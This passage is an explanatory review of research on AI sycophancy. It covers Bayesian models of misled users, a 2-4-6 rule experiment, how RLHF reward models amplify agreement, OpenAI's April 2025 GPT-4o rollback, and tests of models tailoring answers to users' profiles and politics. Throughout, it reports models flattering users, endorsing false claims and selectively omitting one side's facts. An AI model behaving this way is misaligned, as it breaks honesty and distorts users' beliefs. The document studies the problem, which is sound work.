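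If some replies are impartial, a Carl who hears only true facts drifts towards the falsehood only when π exceeds about 42%. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Fanous and others of 50% to 70% for leading models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that the models in that study behaved sycophantically in 58% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15%. Carl would drift towards the falsehood at 58%, while at 15% he would still learn the truth, though more slowly than from an impartial bot. Neither figure measures how an assistant chooses among true facts on a contested question, which is the information needed to apply the model.

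### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

The bot in Chandra and colleagues' model chooses the most flattering thing it can say. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, the psychologists Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths show that a milder form of sycophancy is enough to mislead. Their assistant gives the user examples like those she would see if her hypothesis were true.

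Suppose the evidence so far justifies 70% confidence in hypothesis A and 30% in hypothesis B. Of 100 people who have seen this evidence, 70 tell the assistant they favour A and 30 say they favour B. If the assistant keeps giving each person examples that fit what they said, the 70 will become nearly certain of A and the 30 nearly certain of B. Average confidence in A will still be 70%. Everyone will feel they have learned something, but the group will know no more about which hypothesis is true.

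The proof depends on a cancellation in Bayes' rule. A person's new belief in a hypothesis is their old belief multiplied by the probability of the new example under that hypothesis, then divided by the overall probability of the example. If people voice hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them, that overall probability is also how often people receive the example. Averaging over everyone weights each new belief by this frequency, which cancels the division, so the average new belief equals the old one.

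This balance disappears if people voice the group's view whatever they privately think. If all 100 people say A, the assistant gives all of them examples that fit A, and their average confidence in A rises from 70% towards certainty, whether or not A is true. They would all end up in the same confident camp, whereas users who said what they privately thought would split into two.

### The even-numbers experiment

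Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They recruited 557 people online and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people usually guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Participants told an AI assistant their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They did this twice more, each time after seeing a new sequence. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supplied all the sequences.

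The researchers varied how the assistant chose the sequences. In one condition, it offered sequences that confirmed the guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had said "increases by 2". In another, it offered sequences that contradicted the guess but fitted the true rule, such as 2-8-14. In a third, participants saw even numbers from a random list unrelated to their guesses. In the fourth, the assistant ran the game with no instructions on how to choose sequences.

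| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who saw random sequences found the correct rule five times as often as people who used the baseline assistant. They also lost most of their confidence, which was appropriate because the numbers kept conflicting with their guesses. People who used the baseline assistant became slightly more confident in their guesses, which were nearly always wrong.

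The result for deliberate confirmation is weaker. People found the rule less often when the assistant confirmed their guess than when it contradicted it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups differed much more clearly in confidence. In the random condition, 16% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming condition. Confused people may have been more likely to drop out, but dropout on that scale could not explain a fivefold difference in discovery.

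A fifth group used an assistant instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule. That is twice the rate for the baseline assistant, so warmth is unlikely to explain the baseline's poor result. The assistant's choice of examples seems to matter more. Batista and Griffiths accept that approval tuning may not explain that choice, because an assistant may interpret a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it.

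As with the skin cream, identity can hardly explain the result. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that an agreeable assistant can do harm on any subject where the user already has an opinion. It doesn't show how large the harm would be on gun laws, where people have stronger opinions and have heard many of the arguments before. Live political chats are a better test of that, particularly if researchers vary one-sided facts and validation separately.

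### Other sources of information

The users in these models learn only from the bot, whereas Carl also reads the news and talks to people. By Chandra and colleagues' numbers, he would need about seven impartial facts from elsewhere to cancel every five from the bot that is always sycophantic but truthful. That would be hard if he mostly asks his assistant, but manageable if he reads widely.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled people who do have another source. In their simulations, scientists compare an old treatment with a new one that is in fact slightly better. Policy makers hear directly from some of the scientists, and also from a propagandist who passes on only the genuine results that happen to favour the old treatment. Across many versions of the model, the scientists came to believe correctly that the new treatment was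 better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was not. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

A propagandist always pushes the same conclusion, and a sycophantic bot usually doesn't, but the two differ little for a user who always voices the same view. In the propaganda model, policy makers could hear the same result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist, and count it both times. Users could make the same mistake in long chats. Chandra and colleagues' bot has fresh evidence in every round, but research on gun laws is limited, so an assistant discussing them would soon start repeating itself. A careful user would stop updating at that point, but a careless one would treat each repetition as another study.

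Outside sources help less if they share the assistant's slant. Carl's friends may use similar assistants and pass on what they hear. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a Bayesian model to show how feedback between people and AI, combined with too much trust in the AI, could entrench false beliefs across a population. It also found that users' ideas in real chat logs became less diverse after the release of some new model versions, which partly supports the hypothesis. This process would make people's beliefs more alike, whereas assistants that adapt to each user would move Nora's and Carl's beliefs further apart.

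### Users who suspect flattery

A trusting user never notices that the bot agrees with everything she says. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and learns about π and H together. If the replies keep matching her opinions, she trusts them less.

A suspicious user's risk of delusion was much lower than a trusting user's, and it was small in all cases. The chart for suspicious users stops at 1.5%, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, while the one for trusting users goes up to 60%. The suspicious user's risk was still higher than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but it fell once π reached 0.6, because flattery that frequent is easy to spot. A bot limited to true facts was more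 dangerous to her than one that could invent them, probably because selective facts are harder to detect.

People who reason correctly are wrong about 1% of the time when they are 99% sure. A suspicious user who starts at 50% can therefore become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. The high rates of false confidence in the paper all come from users who reason perfectly but are wrong about the bot.

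If Carl knew exactly how the truthful, always-sycophantic bot worked, he could even learn faster from it than from an impartial one. He would give less weight to a welcome fact, multiplying his odds for the falsehood by 1.31 instead of 1.5. But he would infer from an unwelcome fact that the bot had found no welcome one to offer, so he would divide his odds by 2.25. His log-odds for the falsehood would fall by about 0.12 a round, compared with 0.08 with the impartial bot.

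Most suspicious users know far less than that. When π is high, the suspicious user in the model ignores the bot and stays near 50%, so she avoids the falsehood but doesn't learn the truth. This probably explains a result in Konigsberg's extension of the model, in which each user goes on to talk to a friend. Suspicious users almost never became deluded, yet they reduced their friends' belief in the truth by 85% to 95% as much as trusting users did. The baseline for that reduction is a user who has talked to an impartial bot and has usually learned the truth, whereas a suspicious user who has learned nothing has little to pass on. Trusting users at high π also teach their friends little on average, because those who are sure of the truth and those who are sure of the falsehood roughly cancel out. Konigsberg instead attributes the result to a subtle bias that the friend can't detect.

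Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some real users who noticed flattery grew sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. Still, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) concludes from its own evidence that people should worry less about AI giving users tailor-made confirmation.

### Adding a wish to believe

In the models so far, nobody wants H=0 to be true. Thaler, whose experiment asked people to judge sources that were always true or always false, also proposed an equation for motivated reasoning. A person's new log-odds equal the old log-odds, plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, plus a term for how attractive the conclusion is, so the wish acts like additional evidence. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, similarly includes value in Bayesian inference.

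Suppose that Carl's wish adds 0.10, an invented number, to his log-odds for the falsehood in every round. With the impartial bot, his log-odds now rise by 0.02 a round instead of falling by 0.08, so even balanced evidence makes him more confident in the falsehood. With the truthful sycophantic bot, they rise by 0.21. The wish leaves the difference between the two bots unchanged at 0.19.

Carl might instead give unwelcome facts half their proper weight because of what he wishes were true. His log-odds would then rise by 0.04 a round with the impartial bot and by 0.19 with the sycophantic one. The difference between the bots would shrink to 0.15 because the sycophantic bot mostly withholds facts that Carl would have discounted anyway. An experiment could therefore find that sycophancy affects committed partisans less than other people, even if the partisans end up with the most distorted beliefs.

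Confirmation bias would develop differently from identity protection over a long chat. *Key Insight* explains that a person with confirmation bias gives more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe. If Carl has this bias but starts out undecided, he would discount no evidence at first, then more and more as the assistant convinced him. If he is protecting his identity, he should discount evidence from the first message.

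A user's wish to believe something may do more damage by changing how much she trusts the assistant. Thaler's participants rated messages favouring their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. A suspicious user is safe only if she treats constant agreement as a warning sign, but a user who wants to believe the answers may take it as proof that the assistant is reliable.

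Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, suggests that this danger depends on how a person handles competing explanations. Participants saw a ball from one of two urns and had to judge which urn it came from, without knowing which of two sets of urns was in use. In some rounds they earned more if the answer was urn X, which shifted their stated belief towards urn X by 1.7 percentage points on average. More than 60% of participants took both sets into account, and they shifted by 0.5 points. About 17% considered only the set that best explained the ball, and they shifted by 8.4 points. A user also has two competing explanations for an assistant's agreeable replies, that it is honest or that it is flattering them. A user who settles on one explanation may be more likely to choose honesty because it is more pleasant to believe. However, Qiao's participants had money at stake and no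 group to defend.

Users' wishful thinking can also give an assistant an incentive to mislead them. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler 2021) models a sender who knows the right answer to a question and gains if the receiver believes the message is true. Honesty can be a stable strategy for the sender when the receiver is unbiased, but it may not be when the receiver believes welcome news more readily. In the paper's experiment, senders whose pay depended on seeming truthful sent 34% more false messages than senders on fixed pay. They were 7 percentage points more likely to send a false message when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did, and receivers rated both groups of senders as equally truthful. The senders were human, but tuning an assistant on users' ratings of its accuracy could create the same incentive.

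## What training signals reward

Thaler's senders lied more often when their pay depended on seeming truthful. In an assistant's training, the role of pay is played by *reward*, a score that determines which answers become more likely. Approval tuning teaches flattery only if flattering answers tend to score higher than honest ones. Researchers have looked for this difference in people's choices between answers, in the scores developers derive from those choices, and in models trained on different signals.

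### How choices become a reward

People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human choices between answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Under the common Bradley–Terry method, the reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first answer to the second. Training an assistant on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

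Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure makes agreement more common. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

Suppose a user claims that antibiotics cure colds. Before this training, half of the model's answers agree with the user and half correct the claim. Raters shown one of each prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so agreeing answers score 0.20 higher (the natural logarithm of 55/45). The trained model agrees 55% of the time if β is 1, 73% if β is 5, and 88% if β is 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore produce a model that usually agrees. The effect is smaller if the model already knows the subject well. If only 2% of its answers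 agreed before this training, a β of 5 would raise that to about 5%.

Training can make agreement rarer even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent correction 99% of the time. It wins 54% of its comparisons overall. In log-odds, however, the one heavy defeat outweighs the nine modest advantages, so the agreeing answer scores slightly below the average correction, and training makes agreement less common.

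Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess, and generated 64 answers endorsing the guess and 64 correcting it. On average, the correcting answers scored higher for most questions, but the endorsing answers scored higher for roughly 30–40%. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on questions where endorsement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

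In principle, a developer can cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty (0.20 in the antibiotics example) from the score of every answer that endorses a false claim. But this requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that selective framing makes soft endorsement hard to tell from neutrality. Nora's and Carl's answers differ in this kind of framing.

### The claim that raters teach agreement

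In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and colleagues used AI-generated test questions and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. This difference between larger and smaller models does not by itself show that human raters caused the behavior.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed people's choices between pairs of answers in a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. They estimated how well each of 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, predicted which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, even with the other features held equal. People also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised Anthropic's Claude 2 harder against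 a model of these preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased.

This became the standard explanation for sycophancy. But the estimate averages over all kinds of claims, so it does not show whether raters rewarded agreement in the case that matters, when the user was wrong.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. People may therefore like a sympathetic tone without wanting the assistant to adopt their account of events.

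A seemingly more direct test, comparing a model before and after training on ratings, is difficult to do well. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures social sycophancy at every released stage of three training pipelines. Only 15–48% of answers from the untuned base models were coherent and addressed the user's situation, compared with over 90% for most later versions. Incoherent answers have little chance of flattering the user, so an apparent rise in flattery may partly reflect the model learning to hold a conversation.

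### Sorting agreement by whether the user is right

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reexamined the ratings using an AI grader that accounts for whether the user is right. The grader gives each of the user's claims one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, unsupported and contested. It also places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then combines the two to flag inappropriate agreement. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 examples, although the annotators were co-authors and had discussed their disagreements first.

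The researchers applied it to their three datasets: HH-RLHF (paid workers), the Anthropic collection Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena (public votes); and Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). The figures below show, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
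|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest, and in many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement with valid factual claims, as they should. The datasets differ most on invalid moral claims, where Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred the more agreeable answer (+23.4) and Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one (−2.3). The paper reports only groups with more than 100 comparisons. At that minimum size, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so the Community Alignment gap could easily be zero, but the Chatbot Arena gap is unlikely to be chance.

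Raters also seem to dislike wrongful correction more than they like wrongful agreement. In Chatbot Arena, pairs in which only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately were 2.0 points more common than pairs in which only the rejected answer did. Pairs in which only the preferred answer pushed back inappropriately were 4.1 points less common than pairs in which only the rejected answer did. So part of the preference for agreeable answers is a reasonable wish not to be contradicted when one is right, and a developer would want to keep that.

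These results weaken the simple explanation that assistants flatter because raters generally like flattery. But a small gap can still have a large effect, because most pairs are ties, from which the reward model learns little about whether to agree. In pairs where only one answer agreed inappropriately, the paper's figures imply that raters chose that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The antibiotics example began with 55%. A reward model might also learn to score agreement highly from the many valid claims, and then do the same for invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the ratings.

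There are other reasons for caution. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, and voters may prefer the better model for reasons unrelated to agreement. Two more AI graders found overall gaps in the same direction, but the graders often disagreed about which answer in a pair was more agreeable. Several of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best.

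That dataset is less reassuring when only its American annotators are counted. They preferred the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims and the less agreeable one by 4.4 points on contested factual claims, though the 4.4-point difference is within the margin of error. The grader labels a claim contested only if experts disagree about it, so the claim that humans aren't warming the climate would count as invalid. The 10.1-point figure is therefore more relevant to questions that divide the parties but not experts, though it rests on only about 125 annotator choices.

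The gap also depended on the user's manner. It was about 19 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when users made a contested claim and signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, but 12 points in HH-RLHF and 6 in Chatbot Arena when their signals were mixed. If Carl sounds defensive when he brings up gun laws, his message resembles those for which agreeable answers received the most approval.

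### When another model does the judging

When an AI judge replaces human raters, its rubric determines whether agreement is rewarded. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They had a Claude model write a grading rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each rubric had a counterpart that played down the value and rewarded its opposite.

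The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, each with one rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers, the judge scored them, and training made the above-average ones more likely. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested each copy on SycoDrift, their set of about 3,300 messages that encourage an assistant to endorse a doubtful claim. In one message, a student with a deadline in three days has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic and asks whether this is the right approach.

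Models trained on the rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the counterpart rubrics. The rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The average gap grew during training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and nearly 3 at the end.

This difference overstates the effect of the values alone, because many of the counterpart rubrics explicitly reward correcting the user. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. The same researchers found a larger effect when they gave models a profile of the user.

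The researchers also hand-picked the 20 values to produce the effect. When they drew 20 values at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others, such as those for realistic expectations and clinical precision, reduced it. The experiment used one small model and one training method, so it cannot show how much inappropriate agreement commercial assistants have learned this way. It does show that a developer who asks a judge to reward kindness can train a model to give in to users, if the judge's rubric describes kindness as agreement.

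### Warmth without ratings

A model can become more agreeable even when nobody scores its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers, then asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

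The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user also stated a false belief, the difference rose to 11 points. About two-thirds of that difference therefore appeared even without a false belief to agree with, and only about a third is specific to agreement. When users said they were sad, the difference was 11.9 points.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether any retraining would do this damage. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, sometimes more so. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who relied on such tests could easily miss the problem.

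The even-numbers experiment, in which an enthusiastic assistant did no worse than the baseline, may not contradict this, because that assistant was only instructed to be enthusiastic, not trained to be. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried instructions and found that they did less harm than training, and less consistently.

The result from Ibrahim and colleagues makes the findings in *ELEPHANT* more worrying. In *ELEPHANT*, raters rewarded emotional validation but not acceptance of the user's framing. If learning a sympathetic tone also makes a model more likely to endorse false beliefs, raters could teach it to agree even though they never preferred agreement. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained by imitation rather than on ratings, so nobody has yet shown this whole sequence in one experiment.

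### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

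The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

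OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage data, so it measured much the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to get.

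OpenAI called its explanation of the episode an early assessment and said that several changes may have contributed, though the episode is often cited as proof that user ratings cause sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the whole update at once, so the recovery does not show which change was to blame. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

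### Agreement in general or loyalty to a group

None of these signals was designed to reward group loyalty. Shapira and colleagues describe a bias toward whatever view the user's message conveys, so the same reward model can favour agreeing with Nora and with Carl. This could strengthen identity-protective belief if they voice their groups' views, but it would strengthen any other opinion just as readily.

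Raters may also prefer answers that match their *own* beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this should matter most when users rate the answers to their own questions, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They have not tested the idea, but an invented example shows how it could bring politics into the reward. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans ask about gun laws, and each prefers the answer that suits their side 70% of the time. If their messages look the same, the preferences cancel out and the reward model learns to favour neither side. If the wording, or a user profile included in the reward model's input, reveals the user's party, the model learns to score the matching answer 0.85 higher. With a β of 5, an assistant that began by favouring each side equally often would then give the matching answer about 99% of the time.

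If 60% of the raters were Democrats and nothing in the messages revealed their party, the reward model would instead learn a slight preference for the Democratic answer and apply it to everyone. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar preference in all the open reward models it examined, which scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. The raters' politics may not be the whole cause, because the preference usually also appeared in reward models trained on factual datasets from which the researchers had removed explicitly political content. A fixed preference like this would please Nora and irritate Carl, so it does not explain well why an assistant would tell both of them what they want to hear.

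Developers who check only whether raters agree with one another could miss a bias the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases from shared working conditions, and the same is true of those from shared politics.

Only one of the signals explicitly refers to groups. In the judge experiment, the rubric for community building rewarded answers that "agree with the user's group-level beliefs" and penalised those that challenged group consensus. The model trained on it agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. But the test messages ranged from moral judgements to the nature of AI, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to side with groups in particular.

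A general reward for agreement doesn't necessarily teach a model to tailor answers to Carl's party when he hasn't stated a view. In the 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested, the two tendencies did not reliably occur together.

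## How assistants answer when they know who is asking

Researchers have tested whether models tailor their answers to the user by giving them a profile or an earlier conversation along with the question.

An assistant that knows who is asking could change its answer about concealed carry in three ways. It could change the facts, telling Nora that most studies link concealed-carry laws to more violent crime and telling Carl that most studies find no link. Stating the same finding with more or less confidence also counts, because "almost certainly" and "possibly" are different claims. It could change the selection, giving Nora and Carl different sets of true findings. Or it could change only the tone, opening Carl's answer by acknowledging why self-defence matters to him but giving both the same findings and conclusion, which would leave them equally well informed. A fact-checker could catch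 a changed fact but not a slanted selection, because every sentence in it would be true.

### A profile placed before the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on their SycoDrift messages, each written for one invented person. They used the same messages in every condition. In the simplest condition, a model received only the message. In 12 others, it also received a one-paragraph profile, a long conversation or both. A matched profile described the person behind the message, and a mismatched profile described somebody else.

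| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matched profile only | +6.97 |
| Matched profile, then a conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| Matched profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Mismatched profile only | Little change |
| Technical conversation only | −1.45 |

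Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time, so a matched profile raised the rate by roughly a third. The technical conversation, a long series of unrelated questions about mathematics, science and coding, did not make the models more agreeable, so length alone does not explain the increase. A mismatched profile made little difference, so the mere presence of a profile does not explain it either.

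Profiles raised agreement only when they fit the message, but this doesn't prove that the models were flattering users. If a profile says that the user is a nurse, a model may defer to her claim about medicine because she probably knows the subject. A matched profile is more likely than a mismatched one to contain such a reason. Personal conversation also raised agreement when it came from a different invented person, so part of the effect may come from the text's sociable tone.

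All 14 models became more agreeable when given a matched profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was weaker when 32,000 tokens of conversation (very roughly 24,000 words) separated the profile from the message, so a stored profile should matter most at the start of a new chat.

The user's manner seems to matter more than the profile. With no added context, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Some of this gap may come from the grader, which considered the user's openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate.

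The 7-point increase came from profiles that described whole people, so it does not isolate the effect of knowing Carl's party. Only about a fifth of the messages concerned factual claims, and the others were about morals, the user's character, the user's work or the nature of AI. A rate of inappropriate agreement is also weak evidence of which true facts a model selects.

### Two weeks of real conversations

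Invented profiles are tidier than the information real people leave in their chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole conversation or a memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on personal situations. An AI judge checked whether the advice included any criticism of the user.

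Memory profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%. They did not significantly change Llama 4 Scout, but it became 25% more agreeable when it received the whole conversation. It also became 15% more agreeable after a synthetic conversation unrelated to the user, so part of the rise probably had little to do with knowing the user. Neither the profile nor the conversation significantly changed GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, which suggests that memory does not have to make a model more agreeable.

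Jain and colleagues tested explanations of political topics, which are closer to contested facts than advice about personal conduct is. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini wrote the explanations with and without two weeks of a student's everyday messages. The students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views and how accurately each model had inferred their politics. By their ratings, GPT 4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%, so everyday messages often reveal a person's politics.

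Explanations matched a student's views more closely only where the model had inferred those views correctly. The difference was between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale. However, students whose politics were easy to infer may also have talked about politics more, in which case the models could have been repeating opinions the students had already stated. The students' ratings also don't show whether the match came from a slanted selection of facts or from sympathetic wording.

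### The group and the opinion, separately

Fu and colleagues used 450 short news items to separate a model's response to the user's political group from its response to the user's stated opinion. They showed the model each item in four versions: with only the user's political identity, with only the user's opinion, with both, and with neither.

Every item contained evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air-quality standards raised new renewable-energy investment by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. The model had to comment on the item in no more than 200 words without mentioning the user's background. Three AI judges then rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

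The user's identity alone moved all 13 models towards the side they associated with the user's group. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 were the most responsive, moving up to 9 points to the right for right-leaning groups and up to 7 points to the left for left-leaning ones. Stated opinions also moved most models, but models that responded more to identity tended to respond less to opinion (a correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models). Llama 3.3 70B was among the least responsive to identity and the most responsive to opinion, while Kimi K2.5 moved away from whatever opinion the user expressed. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore give good scores to some of the models most likely to tailor an answer to Carl's party.

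The judges also recorded how the comments were slanted. The table shows how often they found two of the four kinds of slant.

| What the model knew about the user | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Identity and opinion | 49% | 39% |

When the models knew the user's group, the share of comments that left out one side's facts more than doubled. Even so, four in five of the identity-only comments were not flagged for this, although the models' overall stance had clearly moved. Much of the tailoring must therefore have happened in ways that look balanced.

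Some of the invented users disagreed with their own group. Most models leaned towards the user's opinion in these cases, but when a user from a strongly conservative group argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B moved almost 7 points to the right. An assistant that behaved this way would respond to Carl's private doubts by arguing for his party's position. The exact figures are uncertain because the three judges agreed less when the model was given both the user's identity and opinion.

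Fu and colleagues come closer than anyone else here to testing whether models adopt a group's view, but they made the models' task fairly easy. Each model received a short description of one of nine groups identified by the Pew Research Center, including the group's political profile, rather than just a label such as "Republican", so it had little to guess. The judges' ratings of 100 comments correlated moderately with people's ratings (0.63).

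The news items also called for opinions on policy, so they had no correct answers. The experiment shows that models change what they select and emphasize for a group, but not whether they would change a fact.

### Advice and argument

Knowing more about a user does not always make a model more likely to defer to them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared the answers of nine models with and without an invented user profile. An AI judge compared the two answers on questions such as which was more sympathetic and which more readily accepted the user's view of things.

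Giving models a profile of the user generally made their answers more sympathetic and deferential, but the effect on substance varied. When users asked for personal advice, models with a profile were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, and used details from the profile to suggest another way of seeing it. When users asked whether they had behaved badly, the profile changed the tone of the answer but not the judgment about who was responsible. In debates, models with a profile were more open to the user's position.

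Kelley and Riedl attribute these differences to the assistant's role. An adviser can use personal details to explain why someone may be mistaken, whereas a peer in a debate wants to preserve common ground. This is plausible, but the advice and debate tests also differed in other ways. In the debates, the researchers told the model which position to defend, and the user then announced strong agreement or disagreement. The advice questions involved no such confrontation. A model also has less reason to stick to a position it has just been assigned.

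Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates between two copies of the same model. The copy defending a position abandoned it significantly more often when its opponent backed each rebuttal with invented personal experience. But an appeal to experience is also a new argument, so the defender may have been responding to that argument as well as to who was speaking.

On a set of factual exam questions, giving models a profile of the user did not systematically make them more sycophantic. Models gave up their answers because the user challenged those answers, whoever the user was. This is reassuring, but the profiles described traits such as age, education and personality, not politics.

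### Simulated partisans

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested the effect of users' politics directly. In January and February 2026, they had an AI model from DeepSeek play politically committed users in long conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The model played five personas, ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, each in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The researchers repeated each combination of persona and tone 100 times.

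*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots came to endorse the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. The personas argued for their opinions at length but never named their ideology, so in Fu and colleagues' terms, this figure mostly measures how the chatbots responded to stated opinions rather than to identity.

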